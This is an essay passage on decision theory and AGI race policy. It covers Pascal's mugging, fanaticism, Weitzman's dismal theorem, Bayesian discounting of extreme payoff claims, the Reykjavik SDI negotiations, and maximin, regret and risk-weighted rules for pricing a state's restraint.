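If a state values every unit of payoff equally, even a one-in-a-million chance is worth pursuing when the prize is large enough. Many people feel that so small a chance shouldn't decide what to do. Philosophers call this worry Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward.

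### From the wager to the mugging

The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is prudent. If God exists, believers gain infinitely valuable eternal happiness. If not, they lose only some worldly pleasures. Any chance of an infinite gain has infinite expected value, so belief is the better bet however unlikely God may be. A common objection is that there are many possible gods, and some might punish exactly what others reward. In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2007) suggests a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven. Since every god offers an infinite reward, it is easy to argue that these possibilities cancel out.

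Yudkowsky's own example uses a finite number. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless paid. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion. The stranger's number is far larger than even 3↑↑↑3, which is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) with about 7.6 trillion levels.

The stakes of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. A standard way of formalising Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding another arrow to the number of deaths takes only a few more bits, so it might make the threat a few hundred times less likely while multiplying the deaths by a number too long to write down. Anyone who maximises expected value with these probabilities should therefore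 pay the mugger. Yudkowsky would refuse, but he admitted that he had no satisfactory explanation of why.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned the example into a dialogue with Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he offers a deal instead: Pascal hands over his wallet now and gets back many times its contents tomorrow. Pascal replies that the larger the promised repayment, the less likely he is to see it. This is a good defense, but he soon abandons it. The mugger claims magic powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and would keep any promise, however generous. Pascal answers one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶), and now his probability no longer depends on the size of the promise. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days. Pascal's expected gain is

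10¹⁸ / 10¹⁶ − 1 = 99 happy days,

and he hands over the wallet.

### What it costs to refuse

The devil's bargains described earlier show why it is hard to find a principle for refusing. About 37,000 of them lead from certainty to Pascal's one-in-10-quadrillion chance. The options are again to be reckless (accept every exchange), to be timid (refuse at least one, however much larger the prize) or to deny that a series of improvements always leaves you better off. Beckstead and Thomas find all three hard to accept.

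Bounded utility is one way to justify turning down an exchange, but ordinary caution isn't enough. Beckstead and Thomas consider a theory of risk aversion in which a cautious person gives small chances of success less weight than their probability. If Pascal squared his probability, so that one in 10¹⁶ counted as one in 10³², the mugger would only have to promise more than 10³² happy days. Beckstead and Thomas also argue that if you are unsure which theory of value is right and average the theories' evaluations, weighted by how likely you think each theory is, even a little confidence in a reckless theory will make you reckless.

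Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, argues that we should let the tiny chances dominate because the alternatives are worse. Suppose a sure benefit of 100 is at least as good as a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, however large. If a sure benefit of 1 is worse than a one-in-a-million chance of some vast prize, then multiplying both payoffs by 100 reverses the ranking, although the choice has the same structure. If instead no sure benefit, however trivial, is worse than the gamble, then somewhere between one in a million and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities such that a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower one. Wilkinson thinks both results are more absurd than fanaticism.

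Our state with utility −1/x reverses its ranking in this way. It prefers a 10% chance of 10,000 to a sure 6, but if both amounts double, it prefers a sure 12 to a 10% chance of 20,000. Wilkinson accepts that this is reasonable for money, since your first dollar can be worth more to you than your hundredth. He objects only when the amounts measure moral value itself, such as the number of identical lives saved. So his argument gives a state no reason to race for money, though it might persuade a government that wanted AGI to create happy people throughout the galaxy.

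The philosopher Bradley Monton makes what I'd call the plainest objection, that you only live once.

Maximising expected value works well as a long-run policy because repeated gambles average out. Someone who took a one-in-a-million gamble 700,000 times would have about an even chance of winning at least once, but nobody has time to take that many. Wilkinson grants that this objection has some force when people choose for themselves. He replies that in moral matters countless people take separate gambles, so the results average out across the world. That reply seems weak when applied to AGI, because there may be only one race, and a state that loses can't count on a share of the winner's gains.

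### Does the race resemble a mugging?

The case for racing most resembles Pascal's mugging when one extreme outcome accounts for most of the expected gain. In the fat-tailed version of the running example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining 901,000 accounts for about 900 of the price of 1,000, and the more likely gain of 1,000 accounts for the rest.

The objection about many gods applies here too. If humanity could reach the stars later without a race, a disaster now would destroy that opportunity, and the loss could be as vast as the prize. Suppose that racing adds a chance *q* of losing 901,000. The state's price for a mutual halt becomes

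1,000 − 901,000 · q.

If *q* is one in a thousand, the extremes cancel and the price falls to 99, all of it from the ordinary gain of 1,000. If *q* is 1.2 in a thousand, the state would pay 81 to bring about the halt. A difference of 0.02 percentage points, in a probability that nobody can measure, therefore determines whether the state demands payment for restraint or pays for it. Yudkowsky makes the same point about finite muggings, where any small difference between the opposite probabilities will dominate the decision.

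For the United States and China, however, the chance of being first is far from tiny, and it can be estimated from evidence such as the short gap between their best models. Estimates of that gap could be wrong, but they can be checked as new models come out. A leading state also has a reason to race even without the extreme outcome. With a 50% chance of winning, it would ask for 495 in compensation for the ordinary gain alone, whereas Pascal has no reason to hand over his wallet unless the magic might be real.

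This evidence covers only part of the argument. The chance of a vast prize is the chance of being first multiplied by the chance that being first brings a vast prize. There is no track record for estimating the second probability, which accounts for nine-tenths of the price in the example. Racing is an ordinary bet for a leading state that expects large economic gains, but a state that races mainly for a small chance of permanent dominance is reasoning much more like Pascal.

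The comparison fits small states better. Suppose a state with no leading AI company and few advanced chips has a one in 100,000 chance of being first. The table shows how large the prize must be before a state that counts every unit equally can justify giving up 1,000 units.

| Chance of being first | Chance of winning nothing | Prize needed for a price of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2,000 |
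| 10% | 90% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% | 100 million |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion (Pascal's estimate) | almost 100% | 10¹⁹ |

The ordinary gain of 1,000 would justify paying the small state only 0.01 for its restraint. To justify a high price, such as 1,000, the state would have to describe a larger prize, as the mugger does, which would put the buyer in Pascal's position. Stealing a leading model might improve the state's odds, but the buyer could then ask for evidence that the state had the model and the chips to run it.

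### The one percent doctrine

Governments have acted on small chances of disaster before. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney argued in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain.

Cheney's rule treats a 1% risk as a certainty, whereas expected value gives it a hundredth of that weight. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of happening and would cost 10,000, and preventing it would cost 500. Prevention has an expected benefit of 100, so it isn't worthwhile, but Cheney's rule would justify spending up to 10,000. People often make the opposite mistake and ignore small risks. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which many participants thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than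 one with no risk.

Cheney's rule also fails when there are dangers on both sides. Under the rule, a state should race if there is a 1% chance that a rival will gain a decisive advantage from AGI, but it should stop if there is a 1% chance that racing will cause a disaster. With expected value, the state can at least compare the two risks. Responding to a feared danger can also do great harm. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

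### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman made a much more careful case for basing policy on unlikely but extreme outcomes. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009), he estimated about a 5% chance that the planet would eventually warm by more than 10°C and about a 1% chance that it would warm by more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain" and used that uncertainty, through his "dismal theorem", to argue for action.

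Extreme events are rare, so a limited record can't show how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Weitzman proved that allowing for this ignorance can turn a thin-tailed distribution into a fat-tailed one. He combined this with a standard utility curve, on which the harm from each further loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption then becomes infinite, which seems to imply that society should give up nearly everything to limit warming. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) describes a "race" in the tail between falling probabilities and rising damage. Pascal's mugging has the same structure, except that the mugger invents the stakes, which Weitzman derives from gaps in the evidence.

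Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, illustrates the theorem with a simple model. Warming of *T* degrees cuts consumption to 1/(1 + *T*) of its normal level. If utility is −1/x, where x is consumption as a fraction of that level, the value of an extra unit of consumption is (1 + *T*)². Pindyck compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming that are similar at moderate temperatures, both with about a 10% chance of warming above 4.5°C. The average value of the extra unit is 13 with the thin tail and infinite with the fat one.

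Pindyck argues that an infinite value makes little sense, even if zero consumption means death. If the value stops rising at 10°C, where 91% of consumption is lost, his formulas give about 12.8 for the fat tail and 12.6 for the thin one. If it stops rising only at 50°C, they give 39 and 13. A limit keeps the result finite, but its level still matters greatly. Weitzman also puts a finite limit on the loss, based on something like the value of a civilisation. He finds this less reassuring, because nobody knows the right figure and the answer is so sensitive to it.

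William Nordhaus thinks the theorem applies only in special conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he points out that on Weitzman's curve, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem needs both this kind of curve and a very fat tail, and the tails he found in historical records of economic disasters were not fat enough. The philosopher Corey Dethier thinks that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about the evidence than about which possibilities policy should consider.

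Nordhaus also offers a test for whether extreme events rule out a best policy. A city might calculate how far from a fault it is safe to build, first for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then for the worst in 1,000 and 10,000. If the distance levels off, the tail may matter, but a best policy exists. If the distance keeps growing, there is no best policy, which Nordhaus calls "strong tail dominance".

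The same test applies to the price of restraint. Among the power-law prizes considered earlier, the one with α = 1 shows strong tail dominance if utility is linear, because the price keeps rising as the ceiling on the prize rises. The price levels off if α = 2 or if utility is logarithmic. So the tail need not dominate the decision to race, but it can if the state's utility rises in proportion to the prize.

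Extreme losses are harder to deal with than extreme gains. Utility −1/x has a ceiling but no floor, so our state can't be mugged with promises of huge gains, but it can be with threats. It would give up nearly all it has to avoid even a small chance of losing everything. Pindyck's limit would add a floor, but Beckstead and Thomas are more sceptical of floors than of ceilings, because extra years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

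Most people ignore the mugger because his claims are vague, but Weitzman argues that the less we know about a disastrous tail, the more seriously we should take it. Greenhouse warming differs from the mugger's magic in having a known mechanism. Weitzman contrasts climate change with asteroids, whose risk is fairly well known from past collisions. He also lists "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes, though he considers climate change more worrying. AGI has no precedent, so it seems closer to climate change in this respect. Our ignorance about AGI should raise the probability we give to extreme gains as well as extreme losses, but a state that values each extra unit of wealth less than the last will give the losses more weight.

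### Do warnings of disaster face the same charge?

People who warn of AI catastrophe also rely on enormous stakes. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a dialogue modelled on Bostrom's, a stranger in a pub tries to get Pascal to buy him a pint by appealing to the minuscule but realistic chance that everyday actions affect the future of humanity.

The usual reply is that the risk from AI isn't tiny. Many of the AI researchers in the surveys mentioned earlier put it at 10% or more. These forecasts are opinions about something that has never happened, so they are weaker evidence than the measured gap between American and Chinese models. But someone who dismisses the forecasts as Pascal's mugging can't consistently race for a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruling the world.

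Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, adds that it is hard to find a view that undermines the case for protecting the long-term future without also undermining the case for seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He still thinks it would be naive to put preventing extinction above everything else if the chance of success were only one in a quadrillion. A decision should be judged by how much it would change the risk. One donor or one small state may change it very little, while the United States and China could remove much of it by stopping together.

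## How far should negotiators discount claims of extreme payoffs?

A state that wants payment for holding back has a reason to exaggerate what AGI would be worth to it. Even an honest estimate is probably too high if it is both very large and very rough. A buyer should therefore adjust such an estimate towards what strategic technologies have usually been worth, and adjust it more when the evidence is weak.

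Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the general case for discounting estimates that rest on little evidence in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars more than one with three reviews averaging 5. The beer review site BeerAdvocate adjusted for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scored (3 · 5 + 10 · 3.66) / 13 = 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scored 4.70.

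The imaginary reviews are a simple form of prior, which is what someone believes before seeing a particular piece of evidence. Bayes's rule gives the correct way to combine a prior with a new estimate. If both follow a bell curve, the result is an average of the two, weighted in inverse proportion to the square of each one's spread. An estimate with twice the spread therefore gets a quarter of the weight.

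Karnofsky used this to answer Pascal's mugger. Suppose that the value of your actions usually lies within about 1 of zero, and someone says that a certain action is worth *X*. The claim is so rough that its error is also about *X*. The adjusted value is then

X / (X² + 1),

which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. Bigger promises count for less. But this happens only because the error grows as fast as the claim, which is a fair assumption about a stranger with magic powers and less fair about a government with laboratories to show.

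### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if you pick the option with the highest estimated value, you should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even if no single estimate is biased. This is because the highest estimate is likely to be an overestimate. If three options are all worth nothing and the estimates have a typical error of 1, the best-looking option will appear to be worth 0.85 on average.

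The optimizer's curse weakens as the options' true values get further apart. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported that the average disappointment is 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The 0.54 is more than twice the figure they first published. To counter the curse, they recommend adjusting estimates with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism".

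Something similar can happen when a government chooses among forecasts. Suppose the prize is really worth 10, and ten teams estimate it independently, with a typical error of a factor of 100 in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates then has an even chance of being about 10,000 or more. A government may sincerely quote this figure because it listened to its most optimistic advisers.

### A claim of 10,000, adjusted

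Suppose that past technologies suggest a prize of about 10, with a spread of one order of magnitude. That puts about a 95% chance on a prize between 0.1 and 1,000. The state in the running example claims that AGI is worth 10,000, and the claim has an error of two orders of magnitude. On a scale of powers of ten, the prior is centred on 1 and the claim on 4, so the adjusted centre is

(1 · 1 + ¼ · 4) / (1 + ¼) = 1.6.

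The adjusted median is therefore 10^1.6, or about 40. The variance on the same scale is 1 / (1 + ¼) = 0.8, and the adjusted mean is

10^(1.6 + 0.8 · ln(10) / 2) ≈ 330.

The mean is much higher than the median because a prize ten times as large as expected raises the average far more than one a tenth as large lowers it. With a 10% chance of winning, a state that values every unit equally should now ask for about 33 instead of 1,000, and a state with logarithmic utility should ask for about 7 instead of 59.

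The discount shrinks the tail but leaves a 0.4% chance that the prize exceeds 10,000, and that chance accounts for more than a quarter of the mean. A seller can also push the price back up by making a bigger claim, but the price rises slowly. If the error stays at two orders of magnitude, a claim of a million gives a price of 83, and a claim of about 250 billion is needed to bring the price back to 1,000.

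*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell's sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, reaches the same conclusion. A friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own probability estimates. The resulting discount protects him from some muggers, but it is always finite, so a large enough offer still persuades him.

The discount also depends heavily on how wide the prior is. The table keeps the claim of 10,000 and its error the same.

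| Spread of the prior (orders of magnitude) | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean | Price at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 28 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 40 | 330 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 120 | 5,500 | 550 |
| 2 | 316 | 63,500 | 6,350 |

In the last row, the mean is higher than the claim. The prior is so wide that the average prize was already about 400,000 before anyone made a claim, so a claim of 10,000 is relatively modest.

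Toby Ord objected, in a comment on Karnofsky's post, that the right prior for cases like Pascal's mugging is not a bell curve, even on a logarithmic scale. If the prior is instead a power law with α = 1 and the claim has an error of one order of magnitude, the adjusted mean is about a fourteenth of the claim, however large the claim is, provided it is far above the smallest possible prize. The price then rises in proportion to the seller's claim.

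The disagreement about AGI's tail therefore becomes a disagreement about the prior. Someone who groups AGI with electricity and computers will discount heavily, while someone who thinks it has no precedent will not. Karnofsky admits that people can seldom justify their choice of comparison group formally, and he relies on intuition for much of the adjustment. That is reasonable when giving to charity but awkward in a negotiation, where the other side has its own intuitions. A buyer also has to apply the adjustment to forecasts it likes. With the original prior and the same error, the adjustment raises a sceptic's estimate of 1 to a median of 6 and a mean of 53.

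### Is a larger promise less probable?

Another proposal lowers the probability of a claim in proportion to the payoff it promises. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls this a "leverage penalty" and credits the reasoning to the economist Robin Hanson. If the fate of a million people depends on one person's decision, at most a few of the million can be in that position, so someone picked at random has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of having so much influence. A mugger who promises to save ten times as many lives becomes ten times less believable, so he gains nothing by raising the number.

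The penalty can make people impossible to persuade. In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger promises to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) and tears a hole in the sky to prove his powers. His victim still refuses, because no evidence a human brain could take in would overcome odds that long. The victim later also rejects a well-supported theory of dark energy because it implies that humanity could one day create a googolplex of people.

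Yudkowsky considers the reply that the victim should pay after seeing the hole in the sky. If the hole is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, seeing it makes the promise a billion times more probable and raises the expected benefit to about a billion lives, whatever number the mugger named. But it seems odd to pay while remaining almost certain that the payment will do no good. Yudkowsky says he would instead decide that his original probability had been wrong. However, if a hole in the sky would persuade him, he must already think the mugger's story far more likely than the penalty allows.

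A penalty exactly proportional to the promised payoff is also slightly too weak. It amounts to a power law with α = 1, so the average prize is still infinite, and Yudkowsky adds the usual penalty for complicated hypotheses to fix this. Hanson's reasoning is about influence over other people, so it gives no reason to doubt a promise that the winner itself will enjoy something enormous, such as a very long life.

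The penalty is mild when applied to states. Only one of the world's roughly 200 states can dominate all the others, so a state picked at random has at most a 1-in-200 chance of doing so. The United States can easily overcome those odds by pointing to its AI companies and data centres, but a buyer could use the penalty to turn down the claim of a small country that has neither. To discount the claims of the leading states, a buyer has to rely mostly on the weakness of the evidence about what AGI would do for them.

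### Star Wars at Reykjavik

The best-documented attempt to bargain over a speculative strategic technology concerns the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American missile-defense programme nicknamed "Star Wars". The programme, which President Ronald Reagan announced in March 1983, was meant to develop ways of destroying Soviet missiles in flight, including with lasers in space. According to Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Soviet leaders concluded that its purpose was to stop them from retaliating effectively after an American first strike.

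Reagan met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik in October 1986. According to the US State Department's record of the final session, *Cold War: Reykjavik* (1986), Gorbachev proposed that each side halve its strategic nuclear arms within five years and eliminate the rest within ten. During those ten years, neither would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defenses, and both would confine tests of space-based components to the laboratory.

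Reagan accepted the ten-year period but not restricting work to the laboratory. He wanted to continue all research, development and testing that the ABM Treaty permitted, although the two governments disagreed about what it permitted, and he wanted both sides to be free to deploy defenses after the ten years. He asked why anyone would object to a defense against missiles that no longer existed, and offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev doubted the offer because the Americans would not even share oil-drilling technology, according to the encyclopedia article *Reykjavík Summit*.

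Both men tried to put off the question. Gorbachev saw no reason to commit to SDI before anyone knew whether it was the right solution, and suggested deciding through negotiations after the ten years. Reagan proposed leaving the testing dispute to a later meeting in Washington, but Gorbachev replied that there was no package without the limits on testing. The talks then collapsed. "The price was high but I wouldn't sell," Reagan wrote in his diary, as quoted in Klein's History.com article. Two days later, White House staff were describing SDI as "our best hope of a safer world", according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit.

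Reagan had refused to trade a technology that barely existed. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, thinks the programme helped to end the Cold War, but the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* acknowledges that a true Star Wars defense never materialised. Jack Matlock, who worked for Reagan, later argued that the laboratory limit would hardly have slowed research at such an early stage. If he was right, the United States could have kept nearly all of SDI's value and still had the deal. But the two sides had other reasons for caution. The History News Network's *Previously Secret U.S. and Soviet Documents on the 1986 Reagan-Gorbachev Summit* reports that a deal depended on "an exceptional level of trust", which the two governments had not yet built.

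The Soviet side had sceptical advice all along. Soon after Reagan's speech, the body that oversaw the Soviet defense industry set up a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov. Podvig recounts that the commission concluded even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely to be in place before about 2000. Velikhov and other scientists also worked closely with American colleagues on public reports about SDI's technology and its effect on strategic stability.

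These assessments didn't settle policy at once. In July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research programs of its own, on missile defense and anti-satellite weapons. The defense industry had pushed for them, and Podvig suggests the scientists may have helped its case by recommending further research on beam weapons. Gorbachev later let the Reykjavik deal fail over a system his own experts thought was many years away.

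Gorbachev changed course in 1987. In February the physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly back from internal exile, told a Moscow forum that an enemy could easily defeat a missile shield in space and that the Soviet Union should stop making arms cuts depend on SDI. Two weeks later Gorbachev offered a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which he and Reagan signed in December. The treaty removed the American Pershing II missiles from Europe, which Gorbachev had described to his aides as "a gun pressed to our temple", according to the Arms Control Association's *Reykjavik*. In 1989 the Soviet Union also stopped insisting on a missile-defense agreement before it would sign a treaty on long-range weapons.

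The scientists' advice can't be the whole explanation, since much of it came years before the change. But it did give Gorbachev grounds for treating SDI as a distant problem once he wanted a treaty badly enough. The Soviet Union also had a cheaper option than building its own shield. Podvig (2013) describes several Soviet projects from the mid-1980s to build missiles that could get past a system like SDI. A buyer that can counter a technology at modest cost has little reason to pay a rival not to build it, however well the technology works.

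### False alarms and a famous mistake

Other claims were much easier to test. In March 1951 President Juan Perón announced that Argentina had achieved controlled nuclear fusion on Huemul Island in Patagonia, and that people would soon be able to buy energy in bottles, like milk. He was relying on Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born physicist who let few people examine his results. When Argentine scientists inspected the laboratory in 1952, they found no evidence of fusion, and the government closed the project. But even a false claim can draw a rival into a race, and Perón's announcement prompted the American astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer to start work on a fusion reactor.

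In 1999 a team in Texas reported that X-rays from a dental machine could make a form of hafnium release the energy stored in its nuclei, which raised hopes of a small but extremely powerful bomb. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory tried again with a far more intense beam and saw no effect. Some Pentagon officials kept backing the idea.

Sceptics have made mistakes just as large. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He was right about the methods he knew, which used far more energy than they released. But the physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Other scientists discovered fission five years later, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945.

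Rutherford judged the payoff by the only mechanism he knew, but a prior should leave room for mechanisms nobody has found yet. The prior in the worked example puts the chance of a prize above 10,000 at only about 1 in 740. That may be too low if even one or two of the past century's strategic technologies mattered as much as nuclear weapons. A few famous stories can't establish the right figure, because people remember spectacular frauds and errors and forget ordinary claims.

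### Bargaining when the sides disagree about the payoff

Two governments could narrow their disagreement by paying for a joint technical assessment. Karnofsky gives more weight to a conclusion when several unrelated lines of analysis support it, because their errors partly cancel. If four independent teams each have an error of two orders of magnitude and their estimates centre on 10,000, their combined estimate has an error of one order. The adjusted mean then rises from 330 to about 1,200, and the price from 33 to 120. Four teams that relied on the same growth model would add almost nothing to one team's estimate, because they would share the model's errors.

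Better evidence can help either side. Suppose an assessment reduced the error to half an order of magnitude. The price would be about 430 if the assessment still put the prize at 10,000, and 11 if it put the prize at 100. A seller that refuses any inspection gives the buyer a reason to keep assuming a large error, although the seller may have honest reasons for secrecy. Inspectors could also reveal how to build the technology or convince the buyer that it should build its own.

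When the sides still disagree, they can make the payment depend on the size of the prize. Suppose the seller sees an even chance that the prize exceeds 10,000, while the buyer, after discounting, sees a 0.4% chance. By their own estimates, a promise to pay 2,000 if the prize exceeds 10,000 is worth 1,000 to the seller and costs the buyer less than 10. A seller that privately shared the buyer's doubts would refuse this offer and ask for cash, so the offer also tests whether the seller believes its own claim. A share of AGI's gains is one such payment.

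If a payment depends on what AGI would have been worth, it is hard to settle under a halt because the parties never observe that value. They would have to tie the payment to something they could observe, such as how much the permitted AI systems add to economic growth, though they might learn little about AGI from those systems. The buyer would also have to be able to pay if its forecast proved wrong. A buyer that can raise only 500 can't credibly promise 2,000.

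## What if governments do not maximise expected value?

Most of the prices so far come from averaging the possible outcomes, measured in wealth or utility. If the best and worst outcomes are both unbounded, that average doesn't exist. A chance of an infinite gain adds infinity to the sum, a chance of an infinite loss subtracts infinity, and infinity minus infinity has no definite value. Expected value then can't be used to rank racing against holding back, or to price the difference between them.

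Nover and Hájek, in *Vexing expectations*, illustrate the problem with the Pasadena game, a relative of the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, winning $2 if that takes one toss, losing $2 if it takes two, winning $2.67 if it takes three, losing $4 if it takes four, and so on. Multiplied by their probabilities, these payoffs contribute

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The terms add up to about 0.69 in this order. Taking two negative terms after each positive one gives about 0.35, and other orders can give any total, including plus or minus infinity, although the game hasn't changed.

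A state with logarithmic utility could face this problem, because its utility rises without limit as it gets richer and falls without limit as its wealth approaches zero. If racing carries any chance, however small, of both infinite output and total ruin, the expected utility of racing is undefined. Utility of −1/x, where x is wealth, also falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. If racing and signing an agreement both carry some chance of total ruin, both then have an expected utility of minus infinity, and the state can't compare them.

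Physical limits keep the real gains finite, and analysts can also put a limit on the losses, but the answer may then depend on the limits they choose. Suppose a state that cares about future generations thinks racing carries a 10% chance of a gain and a 10% chance of a loss, each of at least 1,000 and each with a power-law tail of α = 1. If the limits are equal, the expected gain and loss cancel. Each tenfold increase in the limit on gains raises the value of racing by about 230, and the same increase in the limit on losses lowers it by about as much.

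The philosopher Mark Colyvan argued that whether to play the Pasadena game is a badly posed question. *Perplexing expectations* (2006), a sequel to the original paper on the game, replies that the question is legitimate. Colyvan also argued that people should use several decision rules, including dominance. An option dominates another if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in at least one case. Almost everyone accepts dominance, but it often leaves several options to choose from. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) note that there is no single best rule for choosing among those, only more or less reasonable ones.

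### Two options and six cases

Suppose a state can either race or sign an agreement to halt, in return for a payment *T*. A safe win leaves it with 10,000 (rounded down from 10,100), a rival's win leaves it with 10, and a disaster leaves it with 1. If the agreement holds, the state has 100 + *T*. If the rival breaks it, the state loses the payment and ends up with 10 if the rival wins or 1 if there is a disaster.

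| What the state doesn't know | Race | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| It would win safely, and the rival would keep the agreement | 10,000 | 100 + T |
| It would win safely, but the rival would break the agreement and win | 10,000 | 10 |
| The rival would win a race, but would keep the agreement | 10 | 100 + T |
| The rival would win a race, and would break the agreement and win | 10 | 10 |
| A race would end in disaster, but the rival would keep the agreement | 1 | 100 + T |
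| A race would end in disaster, and the rival would break the agreement and cause one anyway | 1 | 1 |

For any payment below 9,900, racing is better in two cases, signing is better in two, and the other two are ties, so neither option dominates.

### Planning for the worst or hoping for the best

The maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here both options can end in disaster, which leaves the state with 1, so maximin gives a tie. No payment can break the tie, because the state loses the payment in a disaster. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, found the same problem with precaution in general, because every option carries risks and a rule against taking any risk would forbid every step, "including no step at all".

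If the rival were certain to comply, the worst result of signing would be 100, and the state would sign without being paid. A buyer dealing with such a state should therefore spend its money on verification instead of compensation.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that looks at the best outcome as well. It gives the best outcome a weight *h* between 0 and 1, which measures the chooser's optimism, and gives the worst outcome the remaining weight:

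h · best + (1 − h) · worst.

The worst outcomes are equal, so the choice depends only on the best ones. A state with any optimism will race unless the payment reaches 9,900, the amount that makes a successful agreement as good as winning.

### Why regret favours racing

A state that follows minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, defines regret as the gap between the best result available in a given case and the result of the option chosen.

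If our state races into a disaster when the rival would have kept an unpaid agreement, it regrets a loss of 99. If it signs and the rival cheats and wins a race that our state could have won, it regrets a loss of 9,990. The rule favours racing when payoffs are measured in wealth, because the missed prize is so much larger than anything the state already has, but a different utility function can change this.

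| Utility | Largest regret from racing | Largest regret from signing unpaid | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts equally | 99 | 9,990 | 9,891 |
| ln(x) | 4.6 | 6.9 | 900 |
| −1/x | 0.99 | 0.0999 | none |

With the utility function −1/x, the prize adds very little utility while a disaster destroys a lot, so the state signs without payment. It would do so even if the prize were infinite.

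Minimax regret does not use probabilities. A state that values every unit equally and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning would demand the same 9,891 as the favourite, and its demand would rise by one unit for each unit added to the prize. Dropping expected value can therefore strengthen the original argument, because with an unlimited prize no finite payment would be enough, whatever the state's chance of winning.

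Even the result for −1/x depends on the table's assumption that AGI is equally safe whoever builds it. We can add a case in which our state would win safely but the rival would break the agreement and cause a disaster, much like the fear behind Tan's "saviour premium". The largest regret is then 0.9999 from signing and 0.99 from racing, so the state races. It would now need a payment of 9,900 to sign. With an unlimited prize, no finite payment would be enough, despite the ceiling on the state's utility, because both regrets are measured from the same disaster and the payment always leaves the state slightly short of the ceiling.

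Manski shows that when a choice can be divided, minimax regret splits it between the options to limit the damage from either mistake. If the agreement were certain to hold and the payoffs divided in proportion to effort, a state like ours that valued every unit equally would, under his formula, put 99% of its effort into racing and 1% into restraint. With a utility function of −1/x, the split would be almost exactly the reverse. But putting only part of its effort into racing might break the agreement without being enough to win.

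### Giving small chances less weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak keeps both utilities and probabilities but adds an attitude to risk. Arrange the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and let P₂ be the chance of doing at least as well as the second, P₃ the chance of doing at least as well as the third, and so on. Risk-weighted expected utility is then

u₁ + r(P₂) · (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) · (u₃ − u₂) + …

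The chooser is sure to get at least the worst outcome, and each improvement on it is weighted by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains that *r* must rise continuously from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², a 10% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 1%.

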